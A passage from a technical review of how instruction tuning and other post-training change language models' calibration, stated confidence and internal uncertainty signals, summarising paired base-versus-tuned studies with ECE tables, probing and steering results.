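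OpenAI (2023) reported a similar pattern in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained either version, so it is unclear which part of post-training increased the error.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked RLHF-trained models to state their confidence in each answer, and the stated numbers were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Post-training might distort a model's probabilities but leave it able to report its uncertainty in words. Later comparisons were less favourable to stated confidence. According to Kim and Kang, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples worked better, and Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities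 worked better on less common questions.

### Separating the tuning from the chat format

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, so an ordinary comparison changes the training and the prompt together. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two with six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each tuned model on MMLU twice, once with the plain prompt that the base model received and once with the chat template. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the answer letter. Averaged over the six pairs, the results were:

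| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning alone raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat template added another 0.027. The template therefore makes overconfidence somewhat worse, but most of the overconfidence remains without it.

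The error rose in every pair, but by very different amounts. It went from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Gemma model got 58% of the questions right, so an error of 0.42 is about what it would score if it assigned 100% probability to every answer it chose. These scores probably cover only the chosen answers, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe them as covering all four options. Four probabilities that add up to one could not produce the tuned Gemma model's Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy.

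The tuned model was also more accurate than the base model in every pair, by 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points. The researchers counted only the option with the highest probability, so that option must have changed on some questions. This counts against even the weaker version of the claim about answers. But the prompt contained no worked examples, so part of the gain may come from the tuned models' greater exposure to multiple-choice tests.

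Instruction tuning usually raises calibration error, but some pairs show the opposite. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests into categories without examples. The tuned version was less well calibrated than the base model in five of eight pairs and better calibrated in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, tuning reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.066. The study's method for estimating confidence from free text was approximate, and its task has little to do with factual recall, but the results suggest that tuning does not inevitably cause overconfidence.

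The format of the reply can also affect confidence. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, an ICLR 2024 workshop paper, He, Cui and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format. Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of replying with a letter, including 0.3 for "B". After tuning, it always replies with a letter and gives "B" 0.6. The raw probability of "B" has doubled, but its share among the letters is still 60%. To test whether overconfidence is only a side effect of learning the format, He and colleagues fine-tuned models under artificial versions of the alignment process. They concluded that one reason for overconfidence is a change in the uncertainty about the answer itself.

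### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A chat template also marks who wrote an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked tuned models how likely it was to be right. They measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU, confidence averaged 16 points higher in the assistant's turn for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The gap also appeared on math problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it ranged from 8 to 22 points.

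Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answer because, if it had been unsure, it would have answered differently. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted each of the four options, including the three the model would not have picked. Labeling the turn as the model's was therefore enough to raise its confidence. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

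Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on base models, so the experiment does not show where the bias comes from. Instruction tuning might only strengthen a bias learned in pretraining, from text in which speakers usually stand by what they have said.

The bias does suggest a cheap correction, which is to copy the model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it. This table gives the average ECE over the six pairs on MMLU:

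| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer helped with every measure. It made the tuned models better calibrated than the base models for phrases, but their error for P(True) was still about twice that of the base models.

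### Whether tuning improves stated confidence

The first row of that table shows that the same base models that gave well-calibrated answer probabilities did badly when asked to state their confidence as a percentage or a phrase. A base model's probabilities can thus contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In these six pairs, tuning made the stated confidence even less accurate.

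A second study from 2026 found an improvement in most cases. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, which covers grade-school science, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They first took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. In a separate prompt, they showed the model that option as the "selected answer" and asked for the probability that it was correct. For Llama on ARC-Easy, the results were:

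| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Entropy of the answer probabilities (maximum 1) | 0.188 | 0.173 |
| ECE of the answer probabilities | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Average stated confidence | 49.2% | 90.4% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.330 | 0.085 |

This is strong evidence for the expression claim, because stated confidence almost doubled while accuracy did not change and the answer probabilities barely moved. Few of the other comparisons isolated a change in expression this clearly. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 57.4% to 69.2%, while Qwen's fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Even so, the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model usually chose the same option. On 1,200 CommonsenseQA questions, they agreed on at least 1,104 for Qwen, 1,065 for Llama and 904 for Mistral.

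After instruction tuning, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine combinations of model and test, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. A lower error does not mean that the tuned models were good at judging individual answers. The base Llama's error on ARC-Easy, 0.330, equals the difference between its accuracy (82%) and its average stated confidence (49%). The error fell after tuning because average stated confidence rose to 90%, which is closer to 82%. A model that stated 82% every time would have had a lower error than either version.

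Qwen had the opposite weakness on MMLU. After tuning, its average stated confidence (68.7%) was close to its accuracy (71.7%), but its ECE was 0.298 because individual confidence values were often much too high or too low.

The two studies also score different things. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options separately, three of which are always wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and states the same confidence whatever it is asked. If it always states 50%, its ECE on chosen answers is |0.80 − 0.50| = 0.30. Over all four options, only 25% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is |0.25 − 0.50| = 0.25. Raising the stated confidence to 90% improves the first score and worsens the second:

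| What the model states | ECE on chosen answers | ECE over all four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every option | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 90% for every option | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 90% for the chosen option, 3.3% for each of the others | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If tuning mainly makes a model state higher confidence, it will tend to look helpful when researchers score only the chosen answers and harmful when they score every option. The last row shows a model that also distinguishes between options, and it does well on both scores. The tuned models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study behaved very differently. Only one of the four options could be right, but when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, the models' confidence in the four added up to between about 198% and 315% across the three ways of asking.

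Scoring only the answers a model chooses is closer to ordinary use, since a user normally sees one answer and wants to know whether to trust it. Scoring every option is a stricter test of whether the model's stated confidence depends on the answer it is judging. A system that uses a model to compare several candidate answers needs the model's confidence to depend on the answer.

Neither study scored the same models both ways, so the difference in method is a likely but untested explanation. It also cannot explain everything, because on the one model and test the studies share, Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, both found stated confidence less well calibrated after tuning. ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237 on chosen answers and from 0.348 to 0.513 over all options. Another difference is that the "selected answer" prompt does not say who selected the answer, which may have reduced the bias toward answers in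 the assistant's turn.

### Following a model through post-training

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all post-training stages. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo2-7B, an earlier model in the same open family as Olmo 3, after each stage. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-form answers. The table gives the ECE for three measures of confidence: the average probability of the answer's tokens (first row), a number the model gave when asked (second row), and the variety of meanings among ten sampled answers (third row).

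| Measure of confidence | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Variety among samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Token probabilities became less well calibrated at each stage, while the other two measures improved. After the last stage, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probability, as Tian and colleagues had found for other tuned models. Whether the later stages of post-training appear to help or hurt this model therefore depends on the measure.

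The base OLMo2 model had better-calibrated token probabilities than any of the tuned versions, so supervised fine-tuning had already worsened calibration somewhat. This conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral models, in which serious miscalibration appeared only after DPO. However, the two studies measured confidence differently and used different tuning recipes.

Two further studies found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model overconfident. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared the base model Pythia with Dolly, a version of Pythia that Databricks produced by supervised fine-tuning. The two 12-billion-parameter models classified sentences from medical abstracts by the kind of causal claim in each, choosing from four labels. Both performed slightly worse than chance, with an accuracy of 23% for Pythia and 21%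 for Dolly. Pythia spread its probability almost evenly over the labels, which is appropriate for a model that is guessing, and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.149. Dolly's probabilities were much more concentrated, and its ECE was 0.564.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors in the Tülu 3 models, which are based on Llama 3.1, while keeping answer length almost constant at about three tokens. Errors that met its confidence threshold made up 0.28% of answers from the base model, 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.79% after DPO. Because length barely changed, the increase can't be explained by shorter answers looking more certain. However, the count does not measure calibration, because a base model that is rarely confident will make few confident errors, and a tuned model could make more of them while being right as often as its confidence implies.

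These results do not directly contradict the theory, because cross-entropy loss encourages calibration on text like the training examples. Dolly's tuning data, for instance, did not consist of medical sentences with causal labels. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found a similar effect in controlled tuning experiments. Models became more confident in languages with little available text, even though the tuning data contained none of those languages and performance in them did not improve. The study found that label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, could reduce the problem. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore lead models to give answers high probability even on text very different from the tuning examples.

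*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data separately with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, a control that released model pairs lack. On tasks that matched the tuning data, supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For trivia and math questions, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty reply, so those pairs contained no plausible wrong answers for the model to learn to avoid. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment compares two ways of training an assistant further.

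### Using the base model to judge the tuned model's answers

If base models are better calibrated, they might provide the confidence that tuned models lack. Tan and colleagues tested this by having the tuned model write an answer and then giving the question and answer to its base model. The average probability that the base model assigned to the answer's tokens became the new confidence. The answer itself did not change, so accuracy stayed the same. This table gives the average ECE for tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B:

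| Dataset | Tuned model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 |

The base model's probabilities were better calibrated than the tuned models' own on every dataset. They reduced calibration error by about four-fifths on TriviaQA and MMLU, but by a little under half on Natural Questions and SQuAD. The error remaining on those last two datasets was larger than the tuned models' error on TriviaQA with their own probabilities. Results on TriviaQA and MMLU therefore don't justify the general conclusion that base models are well calibrated.

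Several features of the test could explain the errors that remain. The test measures the base model's confidence in an answer it did not generate, while Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only a model's own top answers. SQuAD questions are about particular passages, but the prompt included only the question, so some may have been impossible to answer. Averaging token probabilities can also inflate confidence. If a model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.3 and then gives "Jefferson" 0.98, the average is 0.64, although the probability of the full name is 0.29.

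Choosing a temperature using labelled answers worked better on these two datasets, with errors between 0.05 and 0.13. But when Tan and colleagues chose the temperature on one dataset and applied it to another, ECE was higher by 0.089 on average. Kadavath and colleagues had found one temperature that worked on three tests, but Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a single setting will often fail when the questions change.

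Tan and colleagues also found that they could avoid running the base model each time by training a single linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, using questions without correct answers. Passing the result through the base model's output layer gave an average ECE of 0.186 over the five datasets, compared with 0.164 for the full base model. Much of the information behind the base model's probabilities therefore remains in the tuned model's internal state, even though its output no longer reflects it.

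### What the extra confidence does

A temperature correction can restore the scale of a model's confidence, but it cannot help if right and wrong answers receive similar confidence. Code generation is a clear example because researchers can run each program to see whether it works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of two coding models on 378 short programming tasks, using the average probability of a program's tokens as the model's confidence in it.

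In both models, tuning raised confidence in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Its confidence in working programs rose by a similar amount, so it remained barely better than chance at telling the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.52 before tuning and 0.51 after. DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Before tuning, it tended to be more confident in failing programs than in working ones. Afterwards, it ranked working programs higher slightly more often than chance. A model can therefore become more overconfident and better at recognising its errors at the same time.

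Rathnasuriya and Yang also rescaled the confidence of tuned coding models to match how often their programs worked. For CodeLlama, this improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But predicting the overall success rate of 46% for every program would also score 0.248, so rescaling corrected the average confidence without helping users decide which programs to trust.

Extra confidence can also help a model keep a correct answer. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions with two options, one true and one false but plausible. They used only questions on which the model preferred the true option and had answered correctly in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. They then added misleading suggestions, such as saying that a user believed the false option or that an expert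 endorsed it, and measured how often the model switched to it.

To see why a model switches, De Marez and colleagues define its margin as

$$S = \log P(\text{true option}) - \log P(\text{false option})$$

A suggestion succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero. If a model starts with a margin of 2 and a false claim from an expert lowers it by 3, the model switches answers. With a starting margin of 5, it would keep the right answer. Tuning could protect a model by increasing the starting margin or by reducing the suggestion's effect.

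De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions on questions that both answered correctly before being given a suggestion. Tuning raised the median margin (the log-odds in favour of the true option) by 10.75, which multiplies the odds by about 47,000. After the suggestion, base models switched answers 23.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for tuned models. The suggestions moved the tuned models' margins further in absolute terms, but there was no clear difference in proportion to each model's usual range of margins. Tuned models kept more of their right answers mainly because they started with larger margins.

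The benefit of instruction tuning depended on model size and the kind of pressure. Tuned models with more than 7 billion parameters were usually more resistant than their base versions, while smaller ones showed no consistent benefit and sometimes became much more vulnerable. Tuning reduced switches by 9.1 percentage points when the user stated a false belief and by 6.3 when the suggestion cited other people or an expert, but had almost no effect when the user offered a reward for the wrong answer. The comparison covers only 87 different questions, so it provides little evidence of how much the effect varies by subject.

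This matters for the independence claim because the spread of a model's answer distribution can determine which answer it gives in conversation. Two models may be equally accurate on neutral questions but differ once a user suggests something false. De Marez and colleagues note that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to mislead, although they did not test this. The same mechanism could also make a wrong answer harder to correct, but they excluded questions the model initially got wrong.

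### What paired comparisons cannot show

A difference between a base model and its tuned version shows that post-training had an effect, but usually not which part of post-training caused it. Developers often publish the weights without the tuning data. If a tuned model scores five points higher on MMLU than its base model, it may have learned new facts, been trained on similar questions or become better at producing facts it had already stored. These explanations have different implications for the claim about factual accuracy, and comparing the two models cannot show which is correct.

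Intermediate checkpoints narrow the possible causes of a difference between a base model and its tuned version, but they are rare. Among the six families that De Marez and colleagues studied, only OLMo2 had a base model and versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage, all at the same size. Even with such checkpoints, each stage changes both the data and the training method, unless researchers train the models themselves.

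The base model in a pair may also be a poor guide to the effects of pretraining alone. Olmo 3's base model had already trained on instruction data, and other developers may include such data without documenting it. Recent web text also contains many conversations with chatbots, so a base model may have learned some of an assistant's confident manner even if its developers added no instruction data.

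Labels in research papers can make it unclear whether a model was instruction-tuned. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues list a model called "qwen-7b-base" as instruction-tuned, and *Know When You're Wrong* calls an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B a "pre-trained checkpoint". Anyone combining results from several studies has to check which version each one used.

Older models avoid part of this problem. Pythia was trained on The Pile, a text collection from 2020, before chat assistants were common, so comparing it with Dolly shows more clearly what assistant training adds. However, both models were guessing in Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' test. The result shows that tuning can produce confidence without knowledge, but testing the claim about answers would require questions that Pythia can answer.

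## What changes inside the model after pretraining

Comparing the outputs of a pretrained model and its post-trained version shows that post-training changes the model's confidence and sometimes its answers. To learn how it does so, researchers compare what happens inside the two models.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. This list, often several thousand numbers long, is called the hidden state. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the base and post-trained models have hidden states of the same size and often a similar layout. Researchers can therefore take a hidden state from one model, or a tool fitted to its hidden states, and try it in the other.

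### Patching, probing and steering

Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a model reads "The city of Paris is in France. This statement is:" and answers TRUE, then reads the same text with "Seattle" in place of "Paris" and answers FALSE. The researcher repeats the Seattle run, but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the state saved from the Paris run. If the answer changes to TRUE, the copied state caused the change, because nothing else differed. The result shows where the information was at that point in the processing, but not which weights store the fact.

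A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from the hidden state $h$. The researcher collects hidden states with labels, such as whether the model then answered correctly, and fits weights $w$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. If the probe also works on new questions, the hidden state contains information about the property, but the model may not use it. For example, obscure names might leave a trace that lets a probe predict errors, even if that trace never affects what the model writes.

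Steering adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state while the model is running:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups, such as replies with high and low stated confidence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to that direction. This is causal evidence, but the intervention is artificial, and the direction may play little part in ordinary use. A large $\alpha$ can also disturb the model in unrelated ways, so a careful study repeats the test with random vectors. Researchers can also remove the part of the hidden state that lies along $v$. If the behavior then disappears, it depended on that direction, at least on the prompts tested.

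Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a value of 0.7 is a strong match.

### Where the model processes facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used all three methods on base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For patching, they paired true and false statements that differed only in their subject, like the sentences about Paris and Seattle. At every token and layer, they copied the hidden state from the true statement into the run on the false one and recorded

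$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Averaging over all pairs showed where the copied state mattered in each model. It mattered mainly at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

The maps for the base Llama model and its fully tuned version were almost the same. They correlated at about 0.98 or higher across seven sets of statements, on subjects such as city locations, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. The maps for a version with only supervised fine-tuning matched the base model's about as well. Part of the agreement arises because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero, which hides small differences. At individual points, the base and fully tuned maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

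A base model and its tuned version can have matching maps but store different facts. For example, if the base model had stored Jefferson as the third president and the tuned version had stored Monroe, both could hold the name at the same token and layer. The test also only required the models to judge a statement, which is easier than producing an answer. Du and colleagues repeated the test with facts from the fine-tuning data and got the same result, but these included facts the base model had almost certainly stored already, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

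Patching hidden states from one model into the other tests more directly what the representations contain. States from the base model almost always had the expected effect in the tuned model, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones. These might contain new facts, or the same facts in a form that only the tuned model's layers can use.

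The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones to get a direction for truthfulness. They calculated it separately in the base and tuned Llama models and tried both directions on the tuned model. In this table, a steering effect of 1 would mean a complete reversal of the model's verdicts:

| Statements | Probe accuracy, tuned model's direction | Probe accuracy, base model's direction | Steering effect, tuned model's direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
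|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's. Post-training therefore preserved much of what the model uses to judge simple statements, which fits the claim about answers. But a tuned model could keep the same direction and still judge a particular statement differently, so the result does not show that the answers stayed the same.

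### Looking for the source of overconfidence

None of this explains why tuned models are overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence of Anthropic's RLHF models by raising the temperature, so a plausible cause is a change in entropy neurons, which earlier work had identified as acting like a temperature setting.

Entropy neurons act through a step that rescales the final hidden state to a standard size just before the model computes its token probabilities. An entropy neuron writes to a part of the state that has almost no effect on which token scores highest. Suppose the useful part of the state has length 3 and the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole state now has length 5, so after rescaling the useful part is three-fifths as large as it would have been. Every token's score shrinks by the same factor, which is equivalent to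 raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67.

Du and colleagues identified the ten neurons in each model's last layer that were most likely to be entropy neurons. In five comparisons between base and tuned models, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both, and their weights had barely changed. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

Comparing only the weights is not enough to support that conclusion. If post-training changes the earlier layers, the same neurons might receive different inputs and become less active, which would make the model more confident. A better test would copy the neurons' activity from the base model into the tuned one and check whether the answer distribution spreads out again.

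### Signals of accuracy before and after tuning

Base models also contain information about whether their own answers are likely to be right. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes to predict this from the hidden state on 16 datasets of questions, math problems and coding tasks. For two model pairs, the average accuracy of the best probe on each dataset was:

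| Model | All 16 datasets | Five factual datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 72.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 72.0% | 73.9% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude from averages for each layer that instruction tuning significantly improves a model's ability to capture uncertainty. Results from the best probes support this less clearly. Llama's improvement came largely from math, where accuracy on one set of word problems rose from 67% to 89%. On factual questions, both models changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the signal about factual accuracy forms during pretraining and changes little during post-training.

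The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Cohen and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 50%, which is the right baseline only if a dataset has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If the model got 80% of the questions wrong, a probe that always predicted an error would score 80%.

A base model also seems to have no single direction for uncertainty. Probes trained on different datasets usually had nearly perpendicular directions, and a probe trained on one dataset often performed near chance on another. Probes transferred better from one factual dataset to another, or from one math dataset to another. Transfer also improved after instruction tuning, so post-training may bring these separate signals closer together.

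### Directions for stated confidence

A model's stated confidence appears to depend on a different part of the hidden state from the one that predicts its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could answer, without letting it try. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

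The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing a single pair of directions could miss a more complicated relationship, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property, which were about as far apart as random sets. A base model can therefore contain a useful estimate of its accuracy and still state a number largely unrelated to it. This may help explain why base models with well-calibrated answer probabilities did so badly when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for percentages.

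However, stated confidence is not necessarily arbitrary. Miao and Ungar cite a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which models stored a confidence signal near the answer and retrieved it later. That signal contained more information than the token probabilities.

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked each question with different notes meant to draw out different levels of confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state for replies below 25% confidence from the average for replies above 75%. They then added the vectors from base models to the hidden states of the tuned versions. The table shows the average stated confidence at each steering strength:

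| Steering strength | Tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 38.6% | 11.4% | 37.6% |
| −0.50 | 75.5% | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| −0.25 | 86.5% | 85.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 (no steering) | 88.4% | 87.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.25 | 90.3% | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| 0.50 | 94.1% | 94.4% | 86.6% |
| 0.75 | 98.6% | 95.8% | 90.2% |

Tuned models still respond to steering along a direction that existed before post-training. The largest effects required strong steering. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three-quarters as long as an average hidden state. At −0.25, the confidence of Llama and Qwen barely changed.

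Part of the vector may also represent an instruction to give a high or low number, rather than confidence. Comparing replies to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but the high and low replies came from prompts with different notes. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

Hedging in ordinary answers also has its own direction in the model's hidden states. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used a language model to score how much doubt each answer expressed, and calculated the entropy of the meanings across repeated samples. A single direction separated questions that drew doubtful answers from those that drew assertive ones. Adding it to the hidden states made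 the answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction taken from trivia questions also worked on two other datasets.

The doubt models expressed in their wording was only loosely related to the entropy of their answers. Across three datasets, the average correlation was 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Mistral. Using entropy probably lowers these figures, because a model that says "I don't know" in every sample expresses a lot of doubt, but its entropy is low because the samples agree. For Llama, the correlation was only 0.05 on PopQA, where it declined 43% of the questions, and 0.59 on TriviaQA, where it declined 5%.

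Every model in this study had been through post-training, so the results cannot show when the direction for hedging formed. They do show that the uncertainty a tuned model expresses in words can differ from the uncertainty in its answer distribution, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva had found from outputs alone.

### Changing the wording without changing the answers

Changing either a model's accuracy or its stated confidence may affect the other, even if the directions for the two are perpendicular. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at one layer, which changes a probe's reading there from $w \cdot h$ to $w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$. When $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular, $w \cdot v$ is zero and the reading at that layer stays the same. But later layers can combine the two directions, so a change in one can still affect the other.

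Miao and Ungar found that when a model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, pushing its stated confidence further also reduced its accuracy. In the base Qwen model, the average directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a confidence rating and a solution.

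Researchers ran each model twice, once to answer and once to rate its confidence, so that steering its confidence could not lower its accuracy. A probe estimated the model's accuracy on each question, and they steered the stated confidence toward that estimate. On math problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Because the two tasks were done in separate runs, these results do not show that they are independent within a single reply.

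Ji and colleagues steered the answers themselves, adding doubt where the model's samples disagreed. These are Llama's averages over three datasets:

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| False answers given confidently | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Questions declined | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Correlation between expressed doubt and entropy | 0.34 | 0.55 |

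The model made far fewer confident errors, and its share of correct answers fell by only about two percentage points. But it also declined to answer more often, so the intervention affected more than tone. The model could probably still have produced some of the lost answers but withheld them. These results suggest that developers can change a model's expression much more than its accuracy, but can't completely separate the two.

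### How a model recognises what it cannot answer

Abstention gives the clearest example of a signal from pretraining that affects a tuned model's behavior. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j(h)\,d_j + b$$

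Most activations $a_j(h)$ are zero for any token. The directions $d_j$, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or sentiment.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. The features that best separated the two groups did so for all four kinds of names and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", while another was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

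The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, but the features also worked in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them, while removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often and could make it invent facts about a nonexistent player.

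The researchers compared these effects with those of ten random features at the same strength, which makes a general disturbance a less likely explanation. Effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. But the push was very large, about twice the size of a normal hidden state, so the removal experiment is stronger evidence that the chat model normally uses this feature when it declines.

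Google had trained the chat model on examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training repurposed a mechanism already in the base model. On this account, pretraining lets the model distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training teaches it to decline when a name is unfamiliar.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Certain parts of the model normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to its last token, and the feature weakens that attention. Strengthening the feature to encourage abstention could therefore make some facts harder to retrieve, which counts against the claim that pretraining and instruction tuning shape accuracy and expressed uncertainty separately.

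A related mechanism appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how the features influenced one another, and tested the results by changing features in the original model. According to a forum post on follow-up work, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model declines to answer by default and that features for known names suppress this response.

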